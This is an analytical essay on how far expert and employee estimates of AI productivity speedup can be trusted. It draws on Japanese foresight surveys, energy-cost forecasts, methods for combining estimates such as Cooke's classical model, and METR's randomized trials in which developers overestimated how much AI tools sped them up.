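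That middle category carries most of the result. The Institute for Future Engineering (未来工学研究所), in *科学技術予測調査の実現率に関する調査* (2011), a study of the realisation rates, gives the status of each survey's topics roughly 20 years on:

| Survey | Year of check | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1989 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| Second | 1994 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| Third | 1999 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
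| Fourth | 2004 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| Fifth | 2009 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

A tenth of the fifth panel's topics were fully realised, or two-thirds if partial realisation also counts. The fall in the first column needn't mean that experts got worse, because from the third survey on, more topics concerned either scientific understanding or widespread use. Widespread use depends on social conditions and is hard to judge, so assessors often settled on "partly".

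Neither figure measures how often topics were realised by the predicted year. Yokoo did not compare the predicted years with the actual ones, because nobody could say exactly when some topics had been realised. The surveys also looked 30 years ahead, so some topics unrealised after 20 years were not yet due. And a panel with poor dates could still reach 70% by choosing topics that were bound to be realised eventually. To test the dates, an assessor would have to count how many of the topics expected by a given year had been realised by then, under definitions fixed at the start.

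A later check used better evidence but kept the same categories. For *未来科学技術の実現状況調査* (2023), the Institute for Future Engineering reviewed 1,596 topics from the fifth, sixth and seventh surveys. Its staff first searched press releases and news reports, then sent the topics they couldn't settle to NISTEP's network of experts, and finally had people with experience of the surveys review the verdicts. About 70% again counted as fully or partly realised, even though the topics from the fifth survey were all ones that earlier assessors had marked as unrealised.

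Transport and energy forecasts did worst. Information and communications did well when only full realisation counted, and health, safety and the environment did well when partial realisation counted too. Topics that panels expected to be realised soon came true more often than distant ones. NISTEP suggests that transport and energy depend heavily on large-scale planning, which needs frequent review. Cost was a major obstacle in those fields, alongside technical difficulty. In communications, about 30% of the failures in the fourth and fifth surveys occurred because a rival technology had made the topic pointless.

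The expected dates for some goals kept moving later. In every survey, experts expected a way to prevent cancer from spreading in the body within about 15 to 20 years. In 1992 they expected practical treatments by 2007, and in the ninth survey they expected a drug in 2023 and its general use in 2032. The 1992 panel also thought that by 2009 better verification would allow programmers to develop large, error-free software quickly. The assessors marked this forecast as unrealised for technical reasons.

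In life science, by contrast, the 1992 panel's dates were often too late. Yokoo's fuller Japanese account, *過去の予測調査に挙げられた科学技術は実現したのか* (2010), looks at the 46 life science topics that the panel expected in 2010 or later. By the end of 2009, 29 of them had already come about at least in part. In energy and in space, only one or two of the topics expected that late had done so, even though the forecasts were made in the same year by the same method.

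Expert consensus can badly miss a breakthrough, as it did with cloning. In 1971, experts predicted that a related technique would work in laboratory animals by 2000. In the sixth survey, conducted just before scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in February 1997, the median forecast for cloning livestock from body cells was 2015. Practical use is harder to achieve than a single cloned sheep, but the experts plainly didn't know how close the first success was. Yokoo blames the method in part, since a median hides the few people who see a breakthrough coming.

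### Forecasts of costs and growth

Forecast dates are hard to score when people disagree about what counts as arrival. The cost of electricity from a wind farm is much better defined, but experts have forecast that wrongly too. Wiser and colleagues (2016) surveyed 163 wind-power specialists. In their median scenario, costs would fall 24–30% by 2030 and 35–41% by 2050, depending on the type of wind farm. They gave a 10% chance that costs would fall more than 40% by 2030.

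Costs then fell far faster than the experts had predicted. In a second survey by Wiser and colleagues (2021), the new respondents expected further declines of 37–49% by 2050. Their forecast of costs in 2050 was about 50% below the one the first group had made five years earlier.

Forecasts for other energy technologies were also wrong. Meng and colleagues (2021) compared forecasts from experts and from statistical models that extend past trends with the costs observed in 2019. Both methods underestimated progress in almost all the technologies, so using the models instead of the experts would not have removed the error. The researchers suggest that new policies and markets had changed the whole sector.

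Economists' forecasts of productivity growth have a similar weakness at turning points. US labour productivity grew by about 2.8% a year from 1995 to 2004, roughly twice the rate of the previous two decades, and then by about 1.3% a year until 2016. Edge, Laubach and Williams (2007), in *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth*, found that economists' long-run forecasts adjusted only gradually to the slowdown of the 1970s and the acceleration of the 1990s. The forecasts were described very well by a simple rule that shifts the estimate a little each time new data differ from it.

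The caution was reasonable, because productivity figures are noisy and it is hard to tell whether two good years are luck or the start of a boom. But forecasts that follow such a rule will be too low for years after growth speeds up and too high for years after it slows. Official projections were too high after the boom ended. The Congressional Budget Office, which prepares budget projections for the US Congress, repeatedly lowered its estimates of potential output in the years after 2007.

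A forecaster can allow for such risks by giving a wide range, but people tend to make their ranges too narrow. Rowe and Wright attribute part of the problem to question order. Someone who gives a median first anchors on it and sets the high and low values too close to it. Rowe and Wright recommend methods that put less weight on the median.

Asking about a whole class of cases, rather than a single one, can also help. Rowe and Wright cite a survey in which 80% of entrepreneurs put their own chance of success at 70% or better, although as few as 33% of new businesses survived. In another experiment, students were overconfident about their answers to single questions but accurately estimated how many they got right overall.

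### What carries over to AI research

Past expert forecasts of other technologies provide no standard correction for surveys of AI speedup. Experts underestimated change in wind power and overestimated it in space, and Japan's panels erred in different directions in different fields. An analyst who halves all speedup multipliers because experts are overconfident, or raises them because experts underestimated wind power, is using only the precedent that supports that adjustment.

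Rowe and Wright cite evidence that experts are more useful for estimating current levels than for predicting change, so engineers should know today's speedup better than next year's. Even so, engineers may repeat the same error in their self-reports for years, because they get no feedback that would correct it. Wind analysts can learn from a bad estimate because they see the prices of new projects every year.

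The outcome is also harder to define than most topics in Japan's surveys. If a company asks when AI will automate its research, a later panel could easily call the result "partly realised" and credit both those who said 2026 and those who said 2030. A surveyor who wants to score the answers has to set the test in advance, for instance by naming a set of tasks and the share that an AI must complete without help.

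METR's respondents had an easier task in one respect, because they looked only one year ahead, while the worst misses at RAND were for events 20 years or more away. But AI tools can change more in a year than wind turbines do in five, and forecasters who adjust slowly to new data will fall behind if the pace of change keeps rising.

A Delphi panel inside an AI company might help, but not if the organiser shared only the median estimate. Rowe and Wright advise using experts with different kinds of knowledge. They note that in one experiment that found no gain, the participants all had the same information and so could not learn from each other. Colleagues at one company use the same models and hear the same stories about them, so they would probably agree on a speedup multiplier within two rounds, even if it was wrong.

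Exchanging reasons would be more useful than sharing only the median. Suppose that most of a team reports a 3x speedup, but one engineer reports 1.3x because she reviewed her last 20 pieces of AI-assisted work and found that she would have skipped most of them without AI. From a median of 3x, she would learn only that her estimate is unusual. If she explains her estimate, her colleagues can check whether the same is true of their own work.

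## How combining many estimates helps, and which errors it leaves

In most surveys of AI speedup, respondents answer once, on their own, rather than in Delphi rounds. An analyst then combines the answers with a formula. Different formulas can give quite different results from the same answers.

### Four averages of the same answers

Suppose five engineers report productivity multipliers of 1.2x, 1.5x, 2x, 2x and 8x. The last column of the table shows each average with the 8x answer changed to 80x.

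| Average | Method | Result | With 80x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Add the answers and divide by five | 2.94x | 17.3x |
| Median | Take the middle answer | 2x | 2x |
| Geometric mean | Multiply the answers and take the fifth root | 2.25x | 3.57x |
| Trimmed mean | Drop the highest and lowest, then average the rest | 1.83x | 1.83x |

The mean is a suitable way to estimate a whole team's output, provided that the answers are right. If each engineer produced one unit of work before AI, the five now produce 14.7 units, or 2.94 times as much. More than half of that comes from one person, so the estimate depends heavily on the accuracy of her answer.

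If the five are instead estimating a single common gain, and their errors are multiplicative, the geometric mean is better. The median describes the typical respondent, and one extreme answer can't move it far. A trimmed mean helps when the analyst expects mistakes at both ends, such as typing errors. But the highest multiplier is usually much further from the rest than the lowest is, so dropping both lowers the average. If the 8x was real, trimming it leaves out most of the team's gain.

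The mean also depends on the units. If the survey had asked what fraction of the old time the work now takes, the same engineers would have answered 83%, 67%, 50%, 50% and 12.5%. Those answers average 52.5%, which is a multiplier of 1.9x instead of 2.94x. The geometric mean gives 2.25x either way. This is one reason *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) uses it to average ratios.

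### Why a crowd beats its average member

Call the true value *T*, one person's answer *x* and the mean of all the answers *m*. Each person's error splits into two parts:

*x* − *T* = (*x* − *m*) + (*m* − *T*)

Now square both sides and average over everyone. The cross-term disappears, because deviations from a mean always add up to zero. Rearranging gives:

(*m* − *T*)² = average of (*x* − *T*)² − average of (*x* − *m*)²

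The squared error of the crowd's mean estimate equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their estimates. The crowd's squared error is therefore never larger than that average, and it is smaller whenever people disagree.

If the true gain for the five engineers is 1.5x and errors are measured in doublings, their squared errors average 1.256. Subtracting the spread of 0.914 leaves a squared error of 0.342 for their geometric mean of 2.25x. Yet four of the five engineers are closer to the truth than the geometric mean is. The identity guarantees only that the geometric mean's squared error will be lower than the engineers' average, and here the 8x answer accounts for nearly all of that average.

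Combining estimates does not remove a bias they all share. If all five engineers had given answers twice as high, the geometric mean would be 4.5x, but the spread would still be 0.914, so an analyst who looked only at how well the answers agreed would not detect the change.

### Why more respondents may barely help

Errors can also overlap without being identical, as they probably do among colleagues at one company. Let *s* be the typical size of one person's error, *r* the correlation between any two people's errors, and *n* the number of respondents. The variance of the sum of the errors contains *n* terms of *s*² and *n*(*n* − 1) terms of *rs*². Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the mean:

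*s*²(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*)

As *n* grows, the second term shrinks toward zero, but *rs*² remains. The table compares a small staff survey with a large one, using *s* = 0.5 doublings.

| Respondents | Typical error of the mean, *r* = 0.5 | Typical error of the mean, *r* = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 16 | 0.364 | 0.125 |
| 130 | 0.355 | 0.044 |
| No limit | 0.354 | 0 |

If respondents' errors have a correlation of 0.5, going from 16 respondents to 130 cuts the typical error from a factor of 1.29 to 1.28. Averaging all 130 estimates reduces error slightly less than averaging two with independent errors would.

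The usual margin of error, calculated from the spread of the 130 answers, does not reflect this problem. It would be about 0.03 doublings, or 2%, when the true figure is more than ten times as large. The correlation of 0.5 is only an illustration. To estimate the real correlation, researchers would need to ask survey questions with known answers.

### Academics who predicted an experiment

*Predicting Experimental Results* (DellaVigna and Pope, 2018) compared academics' forecasts with the results of an experiment in which nearly 10,000 online workers pressed two keys in turn for ten minutes. Each worker saw one of 18 versions of the instructions, which offered different payments or other encouragement. The 208 academics, mostly economists and psychologists, learned the average score under three versions and predicted it for the other 15.

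A single academic's forecast was off by 169 points on average. Averaging five forecasts cut the error to 114 points, averaging 20 cut it to 99, and averaging all 208 cut it to 93, about 5% of the typical score. For a given version, 37% of individual forecasts were closer than the full average, but different people did well each time, so the average was more accurate overall than 96% of the individuals.

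These errors closely match the formula for correlated errors. With *r* = 0.3 and a starting error of 169, the formula gives 112 for five people, 98 for twenty and 93 for 208. DellaVigna and Pope explain this similarly with their own model, which includes an error that all forecasters share on each version. For example, the academics badly misjudged the effect of very low pay, and adding more academics couldn't correct that.

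Full professors were, if anything, less accurate than assistant professors. Researchers with more citations did no better than others, though the academics had expected them to. Having published on the topic of a particular version or run studies with the same kind of online workers didn't improve accuracy either.

Past accuracy was more useful for predicting who would forecast well. People who came close on one version, where a simple calculation from the three known results gave a good answer, also tended to do better on the rest. DellaVigna and Pope used signs like this to pick out the top fifth of undergraduates and PhD students, who then beat the academics by 15% on other forecasts. Selecting academics in the same way improved accuracy less.

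Online workers had much larger errors than the academics, mainly because their forecasts were consistently too low. But their pooled ranking of the versions had a correlation of 0.95 with the true ranking, compared with 0.83 for the academics. Staff surveyed about speedup could similarly rank tasks in the right order but set every multiplier too high.

The academics had an easier task than engineers who estimate their own speedup. They saw three real results before they started, and the experiment wasn't about their own work or their employer's product. *Stability of Experimental Results* (DellaVigna and Pope, 2022) found that academic experts overestimated how much the findings would vary between demographic groups, and that assuming no difference was more accurate. Experts may be similarly poor at judging whether a speedup measured in one group will hold in another.

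### Pooling probabilities

Forecasts of whether an event will happen need a different formula. Suppose three people give chances of 60%, 80% and 95% that next year's trial will find a gain above 1.5x. The plain average is 78%. The analyst can instead convert each probability *p* to odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), take the geometric mean of the odds, and convert the result back to a probability. Here the odds are 1.5, 4 and 19, and their geometric mean is 4.85, which gives a pooled forecast of 83%.

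Simple averages of probability forecasts tend to be too close to 50%. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron et al., 2014) attributes this partly to the scale ending at 0% and 100%. Someone who should say 97% can be too high by at most three points but too low by many more, so random errors pull the average towards 50%. The median avoids this effect, and averaging log-odds arguably does too.

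The other common reason is that forecasters know different things. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives the example of a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Two experts each see one toss come up heads, and each correctly gives a 2/3 chance of heads on the next toss. Someone who knew what both experts saw would say 3/4 if they saw different tosses, but still 2/3 if they saw the same one.

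Forecasters who share little evidence can therefore be too cautious as a group, even when each is reasonable. Extremising corrects for this by pushing the pooled probability away from 50%, usually by raising the odds to a power greater than 1. With a power of 1.5, the pooled forecast of 83% becomes 91%. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) proves, within its model, that a small push helps more often than it harms when some forecasters know more than others. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* points out that the analyst has to choose the size of the push, which adds a degree of freedom. A power that would have worked best on old questions may be wrong for new ones.

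Extremizing can also move a forecast in the wrong direction. Suppose that 20% of past trials found a gain above 1.5x, and a panel gives a 40% chance that the next one will. Raising the odds to the power of 1.5, which pushes the forecast away from 50%, would lower it to 35%, even though the panel's evidence had moved it up from 20%. Pushing it away from the 20% base rate by the same power would raise it to 52%. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) therefore includes the base rate in its formula. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) extends the idea to quantities by pushing the pooled forecast away from the long-run average.

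That method assumes calibrated forecasts, so it would be risky to apply to the multipliers staff report. If colleagues report 2x when the truth is 1.5x, extremising away from 1x with the same strength gives 2.8x. Their evidence also overlaps heavily, as when both experts saw the same toss, so there is little reason to extremise.

### Cooke's classical model

The formulas so far treat every respondent alike. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed a method that gives more weight to people who do well on test questions. Its name is the classical model, and it works as follows:

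1. The analyst writes the target questions, which existing data can't answer, and a set of seed questions, often about ten, from the same field. The analyst knows the answers to the seed questions or will soon learn them, but the experts don't.
2. For every question, each expert gives a median and a range that she is 90% sure contains the true value.
3. The analyst gives each expert a calibration score, based on how often the true answers to the seed questions fall where she said they would.
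4. The analyst also gives her an information score, which is higher if her ranges are narrow compared with the full span of plausible values.
5. The analyst multiplies the two scores. Experts whose calibration is below a cutoff get no weight, and the others get weight in proportion to the product. The cutoff is the one that gives the combined forecast the best score on the seed questions.
6. For each target question, the analyst takes a weighted average of the experts' whole probability distributions.

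An expert's three numbers divide the possible values into four bins, with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. For each bin, the analyst calculates *s* × ln(*s*/*p*), where *p* is the bin's probability and *s* is the share of the *N* true values that fell in it. The analyst then adds the four results and multiplies the total by 2*N*. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a result at least that large by chance, according to a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

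Suppose an engineer gives a range and a median estimate for how long each of ten tasks will take. None of the true times falls below her range, two fall between its lower end and her median, four fall between her median and its upper end, and four fall above it. The sum is 12.4, and her calibration score is about 0.006. She was overconfident, because four of the true times fell outside her ranges, and too optimistic, because eight were longer than her medians.

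An expert with poor calibration can't make up for it by giving narrow ranges. Colson and Cooke (2018) explain in *Expert Elicitation* that information scores, which reward narrow ranges, usually differ within a panel by a factor of about three, while calibration scores differ by factors of thousands or more.

Most experts are poorly calibrated. Colson and Cooke found that only 87 of 320 experts in 33 professional studies carried out between 2006 and 2015 had calibration scores above 0.05, the usual threshold for rejecting a statistical hypothesis. About a third scored below 0.0001. In a larger set of 49 studies, Cooke and colleagues found that about three-quarters of 530 experts failed at the same threshold.

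These failure rates may be somewhat too high. The score treats the seed questions as independent, but analysts often ask about the same indicator in several regions or years, so one surprise can make many answers wrong. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) reports simulations in which the usual score rejected up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts instead of the intended 5%. In three real studies, 18 to 21 seed questions carried about as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. A correction of that size would raise a score of 0.0001 to roughly 0.004, so the worst experts would still clearly fail.

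### Whether the weights work on new questions

In an early comparison across 45 studies, the classical model beat equal weights 44 times. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that this comparison used the same seed questions and the same formula to set the weights and to judge them.

Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, tested the method on questions that had not been used to set the weights. He left out one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights and predicted the missing answer. The classical model did better in nine of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Cooke (2008) replied in *Response to discussants*, where he split the seed questions of 13 studies in half and used each half to predict the other. His method did better in 20 of the 26 comparisons.

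Cooke argued that leaving out one question at a time is unfair to his method because it favours whoever got that question wrong. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, illustrate this with two experts who give a coin an 80% and a 20% chance of heads. After five heads and five tails, the experts deserve equal weight and the pooled forecast is 50%. With one tail removed, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second, so the pooled chance of the missing tail is only 32%. The objection is sound, but splitting the questions into one set for weighting the experts and another for testing those weights leaves fewer questions for each.

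Colson and Cooke chose to set the weights with 80% of the seed questions and test them on the rest, averaging the results over every possible split. The classical model beat equal weights in 26 of 33 studies, and Cooke and colleagues later raised the count to 42 of 49. Its advantage came from narrower ranges, as its average calibration score on the unseen questions was lower than that of equal weights (0.43 against 0.54).

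Cooke is an author of all these replies and validation studies, and others have been less impressed. Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020), in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, cite some evidence that equal weights do about as well as other schemes or only slightly worse. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026), which used panels of language models instead of people, found that simple averages were competitive when every member was strong. Cooke's weights had a clearer advantage when the panel included unreliable members.

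There is stronger evidence that some experts are consistently better than others. For each of 49 studies, Cooke and colleagues randomly shuffled the answers among panel members 1,000 times. If experts differed only by luck, the real panel's average calibration score should have exceeded 95% of the shuffled averages in two or three studies, but it did so in 20.

For surveys that report a single best estimate, the most useful finding may be Cooke and colleagues' comparison of two ways to combine experts' answers with equal weight. Averaging the experts' medians gave errors about 1.46 times as large as combining their full distributions and taking the median of the result. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The median of the combined distribution was close to that, but the average of the experts'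 medians was 533. Part of the improvement may come from avoiding the mean of skewed answers, which taking the median of the experts' medians would also do.

Performance weights raised the ratio to 1.65, although that figure comes from the same questions that set the weights.

### Seed questions for AI speedup

Good seed questions have to resemble the target questions. Colson and Cooke report that experts do no better than other people on general-knowledge questions, and that their scores on these questions don't predict how well they judge matters in their own field. Colleagues' ratings of each other can't replace seed questions either, because in a review of six panels those ratings matched experience and publication records but not accuracy.

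A speedup is particularly hard to estimate because one of the two times it compares, the time without AI, is usually not observed. Colson and Cooke describe a study of the North American Great Lakes that had the same difficulty. Nine experts estimated fish catches and other benefits of the lakes as they were, and as they would have been if ships had never brought in invasive species. The experts were weighted by their answers to 13 seed questions about 2006 figures that government agencies had not yet published, and only two of the nine received any weight. But the seed questions covered only the lakes as they were, so they did not test how well the experts could estimate what the lakes would have been like without the invasive species.

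An AI company could use timed tasks to test both halves of a speedup estimate, the time with AI and the time without it. It could give each panel member written descriptions of 12 real tasks and ask for a median and a 90% range for how long a given colleague would take on each, with and without AI. A coin toss would then decide whether the colleague used AI on each task, and the analyst would score the forecasts for that condition. A panel member who predicts times with AI well but greatly overestimates times without it would do well on about half of the tasks and guess too high on the rest. Those errors would show that her speedup multiplier is too high because she overestimates how long the work takes without AI.

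The whole panel can predict the same 12 tasks, so the company wouldn't have to time each member separately. But if one colleague did all the tasks in the same week with the same model, the results would be closely related. Under Calleo's assumptions, if every pair of seed questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, even an unlimited number of questions is no more informative than about 15 independent ones. Using several colleagues, different kinds of work and more than one model would make each task more informative.

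Task times test only judgments about speed. To test judgments about value, the company could ask people to predict how many of last month's 20 AI-assisted code changes will still be in use in three months. This measure is crude, but it would help identify people who count work that nobody needed.

Weighting can't fix a panel in which everyone is wrong in the same direction, and the classical model doesn't adjust anyone's answers. In about a fifth of Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, no expert reached a calibration score of 0.05. Seed questions would at least reveal the shared error. If a panel's estimates of time without AI were typically 1.4 times the measured times, and its estimates with AI were accurate, an analyst could cut a reported speedup of 2.1x to 1.5x. That correction would be reasonable only if the panel made the same error on the work that nobody timed.

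## Trials that compared predicted gains with measured ones

To use seed tasks, a company would have to run a small trial that timed its staff with and without AI. A few research teams have run larger trials in which they also asked people to predict the result or to estimate their own gain afterwards. These trials are the most direct evidence on how far to trust such answers, but their results don't all agree.

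### METR's early-2025 trial

The best-known trial took place between February and June 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. On average they had worked on their project for five years, and the project had 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour for work they already wanted to do. The trial went as follows:

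1. Each developer listed real tasks from the project, such as bugs to fix, and split up large ones so that most would take two hours or less.
2. The developer estimated how long each task would take with AI tools and without them.
3. METR used a simulated coin toss to decide whether the developer could use AI on that task. If so, the developer was free to use any tool, or none.
4. The developer did the tasks in any order, recorded the screen, and logged the working time, including time spent on changes that a reviewer asked for.

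Since the developers chose their tasks before the coin toss, the result excludes the Cadillac tasks that can inflate a speed gain.

The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. Most used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet in Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), which means the developers worked at about 0.84 times their speed without AI.

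The raw averages differ by more than that, at 34%. By chance, the coin toss had put slightly harder tasks in the AI group. The developers had expected those tasks to take 116 minutes on average without AI, against 106 for the others. Becker and colleagues corrected for this with a regression:

log *T* = α + β × AI + δ × log *F*

Here *T* is the time a task took, AI is 1 if the developer could use it and 0 otherwise, and *F* is the developer's forecast of the time without AI. The estimate of β was about 0.17, and e^0.17 is about 1.19, which gives the 19%.

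### What people expected and what they believed afterwards

Becker and colleagues set this result against four estimates, which they had collected in different ways.

The developers forecast how long the tasks on their lists would take with and without AI, and the times they forecast with AI were on average 24% shorter. Their pay did not depend on how accurate these forecasts were.

The developers gave their later estimate in an exit survey, where they rated how much AI had changed the time they took over the whole study. A rating of 2 meant twice as fast and 0.5 meant half as fast. The average rating, weighted by the number of tasks each developer had completed, corresponded to 20% less time.

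The other two estimates came from 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts, who made their forecasts while the trial was still running. After reading a description of the trial's design, the projects and the developers' experience with AI tools, they predicted the ratio of average time without AI to average time with it. The economists' forecasts were equivalent to 39% less time with AI, and the machine-learning experts' to 38% less.

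METR offered most of these outsiders $50 minus a penalty that grew with the square of their error. Someone who predicted 1.6x when the measured ratio was 0.84x would have earned about $21. The payment couldn't fall below zero, so an error larger than 1 was penalized no more than an error of 1. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that such a rule doesn't always reward people for giving their honest best guess.

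The developers' forecast was equivalent to a 1.32x speedup, which was too high by a factor of about 1.6. The outsiders predicted a little over 1.6x, which was too high by a factor of nearly two. By the end of the study, the developers still overestimated the speedup by a factor of about 1.5.

The developers' opinion changed strikingly little, even though each had some evidence from logging the times of about 15 tasks. But the tasks differed in size, which makes it hard to compare seven or eight in each condition from memory.

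METR (2025) later wrote that it had struggled to title the study's main chart because it had to choose between emphasizing the slowdown and emphasizing the gap between predicted and measured effects. The gap matters more to anyone who relies on surveys.

Like the online workers who forecast the key-pressing experiment, the developers were better at ranking outcomes than at predicting their size. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times in both conditions. They also had some idea of which tasks suited AI. It did not slow them down on tasks where they expected it to save at least a third of the time, and the slowdown was greatest where they had expected the smallest saving.

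### Why the developers were slower

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found some evidence for five, three of which concern the projects. The developers knew their code so well that AI had little to add, and they slowed down more on the kinds of task they knew best. The projects were large and complex, which made it harder for the models to change one part without damaging another. Contributors also relied on unwritten knowledge, such as which odd-looking line of code protected users of an older version.

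The models were also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. In the screen recordings that METR labelled, developers working on tasks where AI was allowed spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output and about 4% waiting for it.

The fifth cause is over-optimism. Developers did not have to use AI on the AI-allowed tasks, so any who noticed that it was slowing them down could have stopped. If they had all judged this correctly, the average effect should have been no worse than zero. Their misjudgment may therefore have contributed to the slowdown.

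Becker and colleagues call this analysis speculative, since splitting 246 tasks into subgroups leaves few in each.

### Objections to the trial

Sixteen developers is a small sample. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, reproduced the 19% slowdown from METR's public data but found that a method better suited to so few people gives a wider interval, from 0.2% less time to 42% more. That interval doesn't quite rule out zero effect. It is still strong evidence against a 20% saving, so the developers' misjudgment is better established than the slowdown.

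Lijo also shows that the size of the slowdown depends on what is measured. The 19% is the typical proportional increase in the time a task took. Total hours rose by 24%, with the same adjustment for difficulty. Because nobody did the same task under both conditions, the data can't show how often AI helped, which could have been on anywhere from 3% to 82% of tasks.

Another common objection is that the developers didn't know the tools. Nearly all had used chatbots, but only 44% had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues reply that those with Cursor experience slowed down about as much as the rest, and that leaving out each developer's first eight AI-allowed tasks made little difference. At first, the one developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience seemed to be about 25% faster with AI. A second developer later corrected their self-report to METR, saying they had used Cursor for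 over 100 hours. Including that person reduced the apparent speedup among experienced users to about zero, though two people are too few to show whether long practice helps.

The developers were working on familiar code, as METR concedes, so the result doesn't apply to new projects or to people learning an unfamiliar system. But the forecasters should have accounted for this, since the developers were aware of how well they knew their own code and the outside experts had read about the projects before they answered.

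On tasks with usable recordings, the slowdown was 25% when measured by recording length and 24% when measured by the times developers reported, so inaccurate reporting is unlikely to explain the result. Unfinished tasks don't explain it either, because developers who completed every assigned task still slowed down by 21%.

It is harder to rule out that the developers did more work on the AI-allowed tasks. They wrote 47% more code per forecast hour on those tasks, although the difference could be chance and longer code isn't necessarily better. If some of the extra code was useful, their value gain was higher than 0.84x. But their exit survey answers were about time, so extra value wouldn't make those answers accurate.

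The size of the measured slowdown is out of date, because the models of early 2025 are far behind those that AI companies use today. A participant who works on the LessWrong forum's code wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that a slowdown was believable at the time, but that the models had improved so much within months that it had become much harder to believe. The trial is still useful evidence about judgment, because it showed that skilled people could use a tool for dozens of hours and still be wrong about whether it saved them time.

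### Why felt time and measured time differ

Experiments on much smaller jobs suggest that people misjudge the time a task takes with AI more than the time it takes without.

In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used 24 tasks that take less than five minutes, such as naming an Olympic medallist or editing text. One group predicted how long each task would take them with and without a chatbot. A different group did the tasks after being randomly assigned to work with or without the chatbot.

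| | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
| With the chatbot | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
| Saving | 55.7 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

People predicted their own speed well but expected the chatbot to be twice as fast as it was. The measured time saving was small enough to be due to chance. On the easier versions of the tasks, using the chatbot took ten seconds longer than working alone.

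The predictors seem to have overlooked the time it takes to write a prompt and use the reply. Across all tasks, people spent about 49 seconds writing the prompt and 38 seconds reading and using the reply. The error was also specific to AI. When predictors imagined getting help from another participant, they expected to save only about 11 seconds.

The same mistake can occur with professional work. When OpenAI announced GDPval, a benchmark of tasks from many occupations, it described leading models as roughly 100 times as fast as human experts. As Lijo explains, that figure includes only the model's time. An expert takes 404 minutes on an average task and GPT-5 takes about 4.5, but the expert then needs another 109 minutes to review the result. An expert who reviews every output is therefore at most 3.6 times as fast, even if the model never makes a mistake. If the expert also has to redo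 the failures, the gain is 1.12x to 1.39x, according to the benchmark's paper.

Another possible explanation is that people mistake saved effort for saved time, as Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*. In a separate experiment, they found that using AI made no overall difference to completion times but lowered ratings of effort by 0.61 points on a seven-point scale. This can't fully explain the wrong predictions, because the people who made them had not just done the tasks. It would better fit the second estimate in METR's trial, which the developers gave after weeks of using AI. Some said AI made the work feel easier, though others noticed no difference, and 69% kept using Cursor after the study.

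Experience doesn't necessarily correct the error. Yu and colleagues had people do two tasks either alone or with the chatbot, then let them choose whether to use it for two easy ones. Those who had used the chatbot chose it 44.5% of the time, compared with 27.7% for the others, and were more likely to think it was faster. But these tasks took a minute or two, and an engineer who gives an agent a day's work may make quite different errors.

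### The late-2025 follow-up

METR started a second trial in August 2025 to measure how much newer tools had changed the result. It published its findings the following February, with data from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial, and the other 47 came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones.

METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the returning developers' time by 18%, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For new developers, it estimated a 4% reduction, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero. METR thought AI was probably speeding developers up more than in early 2025, but called its data very weak evidence of how much.

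The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part because they would have had to give it up for half their tasks, so the developers who expected the most from AI were the most likely to be missing. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably led more people to decline.

Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had not submitted certain tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without.

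A trial can underestimate the time AI saves if developers withhold tasks that AI speeds up. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest, so it cuts the total by 25%, from 20 hours to 15. If she withholds three of the five tasks that AI speeds up, the trial covers seven tasks, which take 14 hours without AI and 12 with it. The measured saving is then 14%, even though she timed every task correctly.

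Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks when the coin toss ruled out AI, and one finished none of them.

Working hours had also become harder to define, because developers who used AI agents often started on something else while an agent worked. If a developer spends ten minutes instructing and checking an agent that runs for 40 minutes, the task could count as taking ten minutes or 50. The same work might look like a large speedup or a slowdown, depending on which time the developer recorded.

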